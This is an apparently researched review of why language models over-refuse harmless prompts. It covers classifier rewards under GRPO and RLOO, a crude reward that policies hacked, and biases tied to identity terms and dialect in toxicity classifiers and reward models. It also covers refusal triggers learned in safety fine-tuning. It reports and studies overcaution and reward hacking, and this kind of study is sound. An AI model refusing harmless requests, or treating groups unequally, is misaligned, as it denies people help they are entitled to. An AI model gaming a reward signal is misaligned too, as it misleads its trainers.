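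The researchers also ran a stress test with a much cruder reward. It gave 5 points for one stock refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, regardless of the item's label. The judge classed 48 to 53 per cent of outputs as hacking under GRPO, and 67 to 68 per cent under RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Two developers who train on the same faulty reward with different algorithms could therefore see quite different amounts of overrefusal.

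### Changing the judge

If a policy inherits its errors from a classifier, replacing the classifier should change which harmless prompts the policy refuses. Lee and colleagues come closest to this test, because they trained the same models with several judges. They trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 300 steps of GRPO each. Every condition had two runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the order of the prompts and the random sampling of responses.

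The basic condition uses Jev's probabilities as described earlier, penalising harmful responses to harmful prompts and refusals of borderline and general ones. One variant rounds the probability of harm to 0 or 1. Another sends cases where Jev is less than 93 per cent confident to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which returns a yes-or-no verdict. A third has GPT-4o mini judge every response to a harmful prompt. The last replaces Jev with WildGuard.

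All of these conditions keep the refusal penalty. There is also a version of the basic condition that adds helpfulness on the borderline and general prompts:

*r* = *h*/4 − *p*(refusal)

where *h* is Jev's helpfulness score from 0 to 4.

The table shows the percentage of prompts refused among the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and the 1,319 prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Qwen3Guard classified which responses were refusals. Each pair of numbers gives the results for the two seeds.

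| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama, XSTest | Llama, OR-Bench-Hard | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 28.7 | 8.4 | 17.9 |
| Jev's probability | 6.0 / 7.2 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 10.0 / 20.8 | 47.8 / 76.9 |
| Jev's verdict (0 or 1) | 4.8 / 2.8 | 9.0 / 24.0 | not run | not run |
| Jev, with GPT-4o mini for uncertain cases | 8.0 / 5.2 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 10.0 / 6.8 | 74.3 / 17.7 |
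| GPT-4o mini's verdict (0 or 1) | 7.2 / 6.8 | 29.7 / 31.5 | 6.4 / 5.2 | 19.2 / 15.5 |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness on other prompts | 6.8 / 8.0 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 24.4 / 10.4 | 70.2 / 26.6 |
| WildGuard's probability | 9.6 / 9.6 | 59.1 / 19.6 | not run | not run |

WildGuard has the best-documented false alarms of the judges, so models trained against it are the natural place to look for inherited errors. In one seed, Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 28.7 to 59.1 per cent. In the other, with the same guard and settings, they fell to 19.6 per cent. A fixed error in the guard should push both runs in the same direction, so the rise in one seed is weak evidence that the model picked up WildGuard's oversensitivity. XSTest adds little, because the trained model refused 24 prompts (9.6 per cent) and the untrained model already refused 20.

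The results with Jev are also hard to explain by inheritance. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell in both Llama runs and rose steeply in both Qwen runs. The Qwen runs used a slightly newer version of Jev, but the two versions agreed on at least 98 per cent of the test items in every dataset. If Jev were biased against certain harmless requests, both policies should have learned that bias, so the difference more likely comes from the policies.

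In one run, Qwen refused three quarters of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, even though the reward penalised refusals on borderline prompts throughout training and some of those prompts came from a larger OR-Bench set. The most likely cause is the reward on the harmful prompts, and a pattern in the table supports this. In the six runs that used only 0-or-1 verdicts on harmful prompts, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard never rose more than three points above the starting rate. They rose by more than eight points in nine of the 14 runs that used a probability for at least the confident cases.

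When a safety classifier supplies the reward, its probability score can train a policy to refuse even where its 0-or-1 verdict would have no effect. Suppose a policy writes eight safe responses to a harmful prompt, some of them refusals and some careful answers that redirect the user. The verdict gives all eight the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. But the classifier might give the refusals a 0.01 probability of being unsafe and the careful answers 0.03. If the reward is based on that probability, GRPO favours the refusals, and its normalisation makes the small difference count as much as a large one.

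The training records fit this account. With GPT-4o mini's verdicts, 85 to 86 per cent of Qwen's groups on harmful prompts had eight identical rewards, compared with 40 per cent with Jev's probability. When rewards differed early in Llama's training, their standard deviation was about 0.06 with Jev's probability and 0.41 with either judge's verdicts. The probability therefore gave a finer-grained reward, and the optimiser amplified small differences.

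On this reading, the Qwen runs show a reward asymmetry on harmful prompts, and the policy generalises its effect to borderline ones. I'd treat this as a hypothesis because the pattern was identified only after the fact, the conditions differ in other ways, and each has only two seeds. Five of the 14 probability runs also show no rise. Lee and colleagues recommend the probability over the verdict because of its effect on harmful responses, so a developer who switched to verdicts to reduce overrefusal might make the model less safe.

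A different classifier error could also have contributed. The reward during training depended on Jev's refusal labels, while the test used Qwen3Guard's. A policy might therefore learn vague or evasive replies that Jev scores as answers and Qwen3Guard counts as refusals. This is less likely because Jev is instructed to count deflections and lectures as refusals. But its F1 on human-labelled refusals is between 0.88 and 0.89, so it makes some mistakes that a policy could exploit. Such an error would pass from classifier to policy whether or not the prompt contained alarming words.

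Adding a helpfulness term to the reward improved Llama's ordinary answers but did not solve overrefusal. The answers won 59.4 and 53.2 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model's, up from 22.7 and 34.1 per cent when the reward was Jev's probability alone. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard still ended above their starting rate in three of the four runs with the helpfulness term. The paper's practical advice lists overrefusal on borderline prompts as an open issue.

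### How many false alarms there were to copy

The offline tests of the judges give another reason to doubt simple copying. Jev raised no confident false alarms on the 1,342 harmless responses in WildGuard's test set, so its true rate for similar responses is probably below about 0.2 per cent. WildGuard raised one and Llama Guard 3 raised four, with thresholds set so that each judge left the same share of cases undecided.

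These numbers look very different from the false-alarm rates on borderline prompts, where WildGuard flagged 23 per cent of PHTest. Part of the reason is that PHTest measures how well a guard judges prompts, while these tests measure how well it judges responses. A guard that judges prompts poorly may still judge responses adequately, and the reward here used only the response judgements.

For Jev, the finding is evidence against the simplest kind of inherited shortcut, in which the judge confidently rejects harmless answers and the policy learns to avoid them, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. Jev was less than 93 per cent confident on about a fifth of the responses, and the probability reward uses those scores too. A harmless response with a harm probability of 0.3 would not count as a confident false alarm but would still lose a good deal of reward. Comparing Jev's average scores on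 counterfactual pairs of harmless responses would test for this effect. The effect matters less in this experiment because the reward didn't use the harm score on harmless prompts.

False alarms on harmful prompts are different, because a harmful prompt can have a harmless answer that isn't a refusal. GPT-4o mini was the one judge in the study with a serious false-alarm problem on these prompts. It flagged 58 per cent of the harmless responses in a human-labelled sample of Jev's uncertain cases. When it decided such cases during training, a model that offered safe advice instead of refusing would often have received no reward.

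Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard then rose to 49.7 and 39.3 per cent. Both figures are well above those for the corresponding runs with Jev alone, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. This is the strongest sign in the study that a judge's false alarms can increase overrefusal. But it supports reward asymmetry more than an inherited shortcut, because nothing suggests that the false alarms depended on a particular word or topic. They penalised non-refusals across the harmful prompts, and the policy learned to refuse more borderline prompts as well.

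The evidence is also limited, because the sample contained only 31 harmless responses, all from runs that didn't use GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o mini judged every response to a harmful prompt, and presumably made the same kind of mistakes, Llama's refusals barely rose. False alarms may do the most damage when combined with a probability reward on the remaining cases, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate their effects.

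### Effects that spread from harmful prompts

Overcaution can also develop when people supply the preference labels. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two sets of human preferences, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, then used those models to train policies. They count excessive caution as a form of reward hacking, along with off-target answers and repetitive or wordy text. With an ordinary reward model, the policy improved at first and then deteriorated, and hacking was more common on the harmlessness prompts. The researchers consider it less risky to use two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt than to use equal numbers.

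Their remedy is to limit what the reward model can remember about a text. The model compresses each text *X* into a representation *S* and has to predict the preference label *Y* from it. Training maximises

*I*(*S*; *Y*) − β*I*(*X*; *S* | *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping what predicts the label, and the second penalises keeping anything else. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Miao and colleagues report that the method markedly reduces overrefusal of benign inputs. On the harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 2 policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model in 63.6 per cent of comparisons and preferred the other in 7.6 per cent.

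Those comparisons measure overall quality, and the hacking labels don't separate caution from wordiness, so neither measures refusals separately. The overcaution could come from a general preference for refusing in the reward model, which would be a reward asymmetry, or from cues in the prompt. The experiment can't distinguish these, and it includes no safety classifier that could pass anything on to a policy. I also doubt that the remedy would remove a shortcut like the one about "kill". The compression discards information that doesn't help predict the label, so if violent words predict the labels in the training data, the reward model should keep that information.

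*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* shows more directly how training on harmful prompts affects responses to harmless ones. The researchers trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and scored its output on harmful prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that returns a harm score for each of several categories. If *M* is the highest of these scores, the final answer *y* earned 1 − *M*(*y*) and the reasoning *z* earned min(*M*(*z*), 0.3). This rewarded the model for thinking through the harmful reading of a request before answering safely. The idea is that a model that has explored what a harmful request would involve can better recognise a harmless one.

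On harmless prompts, the reward included the judge that discourages refusals. Half of the training prompts were harmless, and a tenth of those came from OR-Bench.

The first version applied the sum of the two harmful-prompt rewards to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, while the reasoning kept growing more harmful. The reasoning also grew more harmful on harmless prompts, where nothing rewarded it, and the answers there became less helpful. The reward on harmful prompts therefore changed behaviour on harmless ones. The classifier did not directly influence training on the harmless prompts, so its false alarms on them can't explain the decline.

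The final version, called SEAR, gives each reward only to the part of the response it concerns. The reasoning tokens receive the reward for harmful exploration and the answer tokens receive the reward for safety. The researchers compared it with training on answer safety alone and with the summed reward, keeping the data, the classifier and the starting model the same. Their score combines safety under attack, *s*, with the rate of compliance on harmless but alarming prompts, *c*:

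score = √((*s*² + *c*²) / 2)

SEAR reached 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the summed reward and 0.892 for answer safety alone. For each method, the researchers averaged the weights of four training runs, which should make the results less dependent on the random seed than the comparisons by Lee and colleagues.

The repair didn't change the Moderation API, so any reduction in overrefusal didn't come from correcting the classifier. This favours the explanation that the policy had learned from harmful prompts to refuse whatever resembled them, and that closer reasoning about intent partly undid the association. However, the combined score is only rough evidence for this. For the same average, it is slightly higher when safety and compliance are uneven: a safety of 1.0 with a compliance of 0.85 gives 0.928, while 0.925 on both gives 0.925. A gain of 0.038 could therefore come largely from better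 resistance to attacks, with only a small change in how often the model refuses harmless requests.

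## Identity terms and dialect, from classifier to model

The experiments with classifiers as rewards counted refusals overall and did not link them to a particular cue. Researchers have studied two kinds of cue for longer: words for social groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and the grammar and vocabulary of African American English. They have looked for both in classifiers, in language models detoxified with classifiers, in reward models and in the refusals of finished models. No published study appears to follow either cue through all of these stages.

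### Toxicity classifiers

The earliest evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, which websites use to moderate comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined one that Jigsaw, a Google unit, built for Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters labelled 127,820 comments, marking as toxic any that were rude or disrespectful enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on these labels gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

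This could happen even if every label was correct. "Gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. In the test data, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, roughly 58 per cent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005). A classifier that used only this word would be most accurate if it labelled them all toxic.

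Dixon and colleagues therefore added harmless examples. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the toxic share for each of the worst-affected terms down to that of the whole dataset. They also balanced the passages by length, because toxic comments tended to be short. A control classifier received the same number of random passages. The test set consisted of 77,000 sentences built from templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", with a different identity term in each copy. To measure bias, the researchers compared the false-positive rate for each term *t* with the overall rate:

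bias = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

The targeted passages lowered this sum by 29 per cent, while the random ones raised it by 5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. The comparison with random passages makes this good evidence that a shortage of harmless examples caused part of the bias.

The labels themselves are suspect when it comes to dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A statistical model used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller set and with "abusive" at 0.355 in the larger one.

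The researchers then trained a classifier on each set. The one trained on the smaller set wrongly classified 46.3 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in mainstream English (the paper's "White-aligned" English). The one trained on the larger set wrongly classified 26.0 and 4.5 per cent, respectively, as abusive. These errors were measured against the crowdworkers' labels, so they came on top of any bias in the labels.

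To test the labels, Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets could offend anyone. Annotators answered "yes" for 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African American English when given no further information. This fell to 33.1 per cent when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when they drew attention to the author's likely race. Some of the original labels therefore probably reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. However, three quarters of the annotators were White, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

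The difference in origin affects which repairs can work. Adding harmless examples that contain "gay" helped because their labels were almost always correct, but adding tweets labeled by annotators who misjudge the dialect would increase the error.

### Language models detoxified with classifiers

Before chat assistants became common, developers used toxicity data to stop language models from producing abuse. These models only continued text and didn't answer or refuse requests, so a classifier's bias would show up as poorer text on certain subjects or in certain dialects.

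Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on GPT-2 medium:

- Filtering generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.
- PPLM uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal activity while it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on toxicity data.
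- DAPT fine-tunes the model on comments labelled non-toxic.

The toxicity data came from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) found that 14.9 per cent of the platform's comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 6.8 per cent of those that don't. The paper's classifiers, trained on this data, had false-positive rates two to three times as high on comments with identity terms.

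Xu's team measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The gap also grew with the strength of detoxification. Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English, and at a strong setting of GeDi it was nearly 400 times as high. The model was probably close to breakdown at that setting, since GeDi's default setting made perplexity almost infinite.

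Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African American English. The largest drop was in staying on topic.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to spurious correlations in toxicity data, citing Dixon's and Sap's studies, but they didn't test this directly by repeating the experiment with balanced data. Only DAPT changed GPT-2's weights, and it did so by training on the labelled comments, without a classifier. The other three methods steered or screened the text as GPT-2 produced it. The study therefore shows that a classifier can distort a model's output while the classifier is running, but not that a model can learn the classifier's errors.

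In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API, Jigsaw's commercial toxicity classifier, to select training data. Sap and colleagues had already found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and an African American English equivalent 95 per cent. Welbl's team scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, removed those above a threshold, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The strictest threshold left 22 per cent of the documents.

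They measured the effect by comparing each filtered model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) with that of an unfiltered model on the same texts. Filtering raised the loss everywhere, but more on text about female actors than male actors, more on text about minority ethnic groups than European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than in mainstream English.

Filtering created some of these gaps. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on text about female and male actors, 3.414 and 3.412. Its loss was lower on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans, yet filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans. With African American English, filtering widened a gap that already existed, probably because the dialect makes up only 0.07 per cent of the documents in C4.

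Human raters judged most of the continuations from strongly detoxified models that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Identity terms were common among these false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Welbl and colleagues conclude that the classifier's bias transferred to the language model. Of the early studies, this one comes closest to showing inheritance in a single experiment. However, a perfect filter might have had some of the same effects. Abusive documents often mention minorities, so removing only abuse would still remove more text about them than about other people. Isolating the effect of the bias would require a second model trained on data from an equally strict but less biased filter, and the study had no such model.

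Loss can also hide damage. Suppose a filter screens a model's finished output and accepts at least a share ε of it. Welbl and colleagues prove that this can't raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by more than

−ln(ε) / *n*

With ε at 0.01 and *n* at 100, the limit is 0.046, so a filter could reject 99 per cent of a model's output about female actors and barely change the model's measured loss on that subject. A small gap in loss therefore isn't evidence of fairness, even though a large one is evidence of bias.

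### Identity terms in reward models

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, and the models' vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

The ten reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and did well on RewardBench, but they often gave different answers the highest score. In one of the smaller models, "love" and "wonder" scored near the top, while "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. In another, "homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring tokens, along with fragments of computer code.

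To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used data from a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 topics. These users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures, which the reward models did not.

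The most informative result about overrefusal comes from a different search, for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens. "Jews" appeared in these answers both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. If the reward model had treated the group as bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. Its low score on both suggests that the model penalised any mention of the group, as it would if it had learned a shortcut. The evidence is thin because the search covered only one reward model and the answers it found were also full of scraps of code.

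Christian and colleagues conjecture that harmlessness training caused the low scores, because identity terms occur disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses. They had difficulty tracing a score to a particular cause because the reward models' training data was poorly documented, and they found that the choice of base model also affected the rankings. Some low scores may be reasonable, since the name of any group of people is an odd answer to the question.

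### Dialect in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with two complete responses, one preferred and one rejected, and used hand-written rules to convert the prompts and responses into African American English. If the rules preserve meaning, a reward model should still score the same response higher.

All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a user asks where to have a sick dog put down. When both replies were in mainstream English, a reward model preferred the sympathetic one that suggested a vet. After translation, it preferred the one that said "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."

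A policy trained on such preferences could learn to refuse more often in one dialect than in another. But another reward model made the opposite error. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, it preferred a refusal in mainstream English and a reply that gave a PIN in African American English. The published examples therefore suggest that reward models are generally unreliable on African American English, favoring some needless refusals and some harmful answers, more than that they consistently prefer refusing.

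Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. On the translated responses, every reward model favoured mainstream English. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, nine reward models favoured African American English, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no clear preference. The difference could arise because the models penalise something unnatural in the rule-based translations, or because the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt. All 17 models also favoured a mainstream English reply to a prompt in African American English, though again only on translated text.

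A follow-up, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found that reward models scored isolated tokens unique to African American English higher than tokens unique to standard American English. In complete reasoning problems, the models often penalised the dialect, by an amount that depended on the task and the model. A reward model's score for a single word may therefore be a poor guide to how it scores that word in a sentence. The same caution applies to Christian's results on identity terms.

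Yang also found signs of unequal treatment in nine base models, before any reward model is involved. Yang compared the weight updates that different texts would produce in training. The same problem written in African American English and in standard English produced less similar updates than two unrelated texts in standard English. If a finished assistant handles African American English badly, the cause could therefore be pretraining rather than a safety classifier.

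### From reward model to policy

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied a reward model developed by Skywork and the policies trained with it. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and marked the pairs where this difference shouldn't affect the answer. The reward model scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

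The reward model's bonus for such prompts was larger for some responses than for others, which can change their ranking. A uniform bonus would cancel out under GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. If the reward model favours a warm reply for one group and a bare list for another, the policy learns to treat the groups differently. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the overall quality of responses but widened the differences between groups.

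The repair leaves the reward model alone and adds a term to the training objective. Let *x* and *x*′ be the two prompts, *y* and *y*′ the policy's responses to them, and τ a rule that swaps demographic words, such as "she" for "he". Training tries to reduce

½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y*′))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)] − E[*r*(*x*′, τ(*y*))])²

Here E is the average over sampled responses. Each bracket compares responses written for the two groups under the same prompt, so a general bonus for that prompt cancels out. Demir and colleagues used objectives of this kind to reduce the differences between groups while preserving overall quality.

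This is useful evidence that training on a reward model can increase unequal treatment. However, it concerns the quality of responses, not refusals, and it does not show where the reward model's bias came from.

### Refusals learned from human preferences

The clearest experiment on identity terms and refusal, which involves no classifier, is in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024). The paper audits Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, for which crowdworkers wrote prompts and chose between pairs of model responses. They asked for advice or assistance in the helpful part, about 73 per cent of the data, and tried to provoke harmful responses in the harmless part, where they were given no definition of harm.

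The identity terms "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in the harmless part of the data, while "old", "young" and "American" are more frequent in the helpful part. Some groups therefore appear in the training data mainly in conversations where someone is trying to provoke the model.

The preferred responses in the harmless part were often poor examples of how to behave. The researchers read about 4,200 of them and judged only 11.8 per cent acceptable, meaning they refused or explained the harm. Another 43.7 per cent were harmful but less so than the alternative. The remaining 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question.

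Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small base models on three versions of the data: the helpful part only, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They chose older models with little or no safety training so that any refusals would come from the dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then applied direct preference optimisation. The table gives the percentage of XSTest responses that were refusals.

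| Base model | Prompts | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1 | 33.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2 large | Unsafe | 0.1 | 61.2 | 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1 | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4 | 44.2 | 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1 | 26.0 | 21.4 |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0 | 62.5 | 59.3 |

The models learned to refuse from the harmless part of the data, since they almost never refused without it. To test whether refusals depended on the group, the researchers took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and filled each with 50 different identity terms in turn. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 per cent of prompts mentioning African Americans and 88 per cent of those with "Hispanic", but only 30 per cent with "young" and 20 per cent with "older". These differences broadly follow the uneven spread of terms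 in the data.

The wording is otherwise identical, so the comparison works like a large set of counterfactual pairs. One weakness is that the swap may not leave every prompt equally harmless, since a question about discrimination can be absurd when it names one group and offensive when it names another.

Removing prompts with identity terms lowered refusals for almost all terms tested, which supports the idea that the models had learned to associate identity terms with harm. But removal also made the models less cautious in general. For GPT-2, refusals of safe prompts fell by 31 per cent and refusals of unsafe ones by 20 per cent, so much of the change may come from having less safety data. For Pythia, however, refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. A fourth version with an equal number of random prompts removed would have helped separate these effects, as the random passages did in Dixon's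 experiment.

The count of refusals is also rough. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also occur in replies like "I'm sorry, I don't understand". The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of the responses from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, probably in part because the preferred responses included many failed ones.

People provided all the preference labels, so the experiment shows transfer from data to policy. This makes it an example of a policy-side shortcut, not an inherited one. Unequal refusal across groups is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a biased classifier.

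### Which links have been tested together

Each row of the table is a link that one experiment covers from the source of the cue to its effect.

| Experiment | Source of the cue | What the researchers trained | Effect they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | Human-labelled comments | Toxicity classifier | False alarms on identity terms |
| Sap and colleagues | Human-labelled tweets | Toxicity classifier | False alarms on African American English |
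| Welbl and colleagues | A toxicity classifier used as a filter | Language model | Higher loss on text about and by minority groups |
| Demir and colleagues | A reward model | Policy | Wider gaps in response quality |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Human preference pairs | Policy | Unequal refusals |

No row in the table traces a classifier's labels into a reward model, or traces either of them to refusals. The only support for those links comes from comparing separate studies. For example, Perspective wrongly flagged text containing "gay", and some of the reward models in Christian's study gave low scores to "homosexuals", but there is no evidence that these reward models learned from Perspective's outputs.

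### Unequal refusal in newer models

Modern assistants still refuse harmless prompts about some groups more often than about others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, used benign prompts such as "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and benign statements about minority groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 per cent of the benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latino people, its two highest rates. Both are far below the 92 per cent for the small GPT-2 model, although these prompts are different and probably easier.

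The audit also found that protection against harmful prompts differed between groups, so unequal treatment includes too little caution as well as too much. Airavata, one of the smaller, regionally specialised models, complied with 9.0 per cent of harmful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any combination of group and model.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar differences. Among religious groups, prompts about Jews and Muslims had the highest refusal rates in every model tested, and prompts about Taoists had the lowest. Refusal rates were consistently low for prompts about Americans, Canadians and the French, while Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest rates. The study measured how often models refused but not whether each refusal was needless, so its results are evidence of inconsistency but not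 necessarily of overrefusal.

The affected groups resemble those in the older toxicity data, where "Muslim" and "gay" were more common in toxic comments than in comments overall. This resemblance is consistent with a shortcut inherited from classifiers, but the pattern could equally have come from the human preference data that Chehbouni and colleagues studied.

Results from models that take images look different. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six such models refused when shown people from five demographic groups. Four of the six refused no more than 2.2 per cent of the time for any group. The other two refused often:

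| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7 | 54.4 | 60.5 | 49.1 | 58.3 |

Both models refused most often when the picture showed Asian people, but Phi-3.5-Vision refused more often for White people than for Black or Middle Eastern people. This differs from the pattern in text, where minority groups usually had the higher rates. Most of Qwen2-VL's refusals were disclaimers about not judging people by appearance, which may be a sensible response to some questions about a stranger's photograph. The differences between groups are harder to defend. A text classifier's reaction to identity terms can't easily explain them, because the group is visible in the picture and the text may not mention it.

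## Overrefusal learned from refusal examples alone

Small models trained on the human preference data that Chehbouni and colleagues audited learned to refuse harmless prompts, with no classifier involved. Cleaner data can have the same effect, even when every prompt labeled harmful is harmful and every refusal is correct. If such examples cause most overrefusal, developers have little reason to blame their safety classifiers, so this explanation is the strongest alternative to the idea that models inherit a shortcut from those classifiers.

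In 2023, Röttger and colleagues suggested that "lexical overfitting" was the likely cause of exaggerated safety, meaning that models react more to alarming words than to what the user wants. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that adding safety examples to fine-tuning data made models less harmful, but that adding too many made the models refuse XSTest questions. Later experiments examined what models learn from the refusals.

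### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part from harmful training prompts. For example, a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the rewritten prompt, the researchers tried again. They call the harmless remnants refusal triggers, and they wanted to know whether a model trained to refuse the original prompts would also refuse the triggers.

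The training objective has two parts:

L = α Σ ℓ(harmful prompt, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(benign prompt, answer)

Here ℓ is large when the model gives the target response a low probability, and α sets how much weight the refusals get. When α is 1, the model trains only on refusals.

The main test used an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything beforehand. GPT-4o also reworded the triggers at three levels, each further from the original. The table gives the percentage refused.

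| Test prompt | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.63 | 100 | 71.37 |
| Level 1: same content, new wording | 3.23 | 100 | 70.56 |
| Level 2: one detail may be missing | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Level 3: any details may be missing | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The 100 per cent figure is less informative than it looks because, with α at 1, the training data contain no answered prompts, so a model that refused everything would fit them perfectly. The last column is better evidence because that model also learned to answer benign prompts. It still refused most of the triggers, but fewer as the details of the harmful original disappeared. Changing the wording alone made almost no difference. The model seems to have tied refusal more to the events and objects in the harmful prompts, such as the cabinet and the documents, than to exact words.

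A second version of the experiment used Llama 2 and put a short, agreeable phrase before each refusal in the training data. The pattern was similar, with refusals falling from 66.94 per cent for the triggers to 31.73 per cent at level 3 when α was 0.2.

Xue and colleagues also examined the Llama 2 model's internal activity after training it with α at 1. For each harmless query in a set of ordinary dialogue, they found the triggers that produced the most similar activity in the model's later layers. Queries that the model refused were closer to the triggers than queries it answered. This fits their account, but the trained model refuses nearly all the triggers, so its internal activity on them probably reflects the coming refusal. Any other query it is about to refuse might look similar for that reason alone.

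A measurement by Lu and colleagues partly avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned to refuse. They used 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts to estimate how similarly two prompts would change the model's weights in training. The similarity between harmful and borderline prompts was high before safety training and hardly changed during it. This suggests that the base model already links the two kinds of prompt, so training it to refuse harmful ones leads it to refuse borderline ones too.

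### Refusals with no shared cue

Triggers can't explain all overrefusal, since models also refuse prompts that have almost nothing in common with the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on refusals mixed with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a widely used training set, the model refused 95.75 per cent of a set of school maths problems.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner example. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation and targeted persuasion, a deliberately narrow subject. In the run where refusal spread most, refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2 to 74 per cent, although few of those prompts are closely related to political persuasion. Like the α = 1 condition, that run had no benign examples, so nothing in the data discouraged the model from refusing everything.

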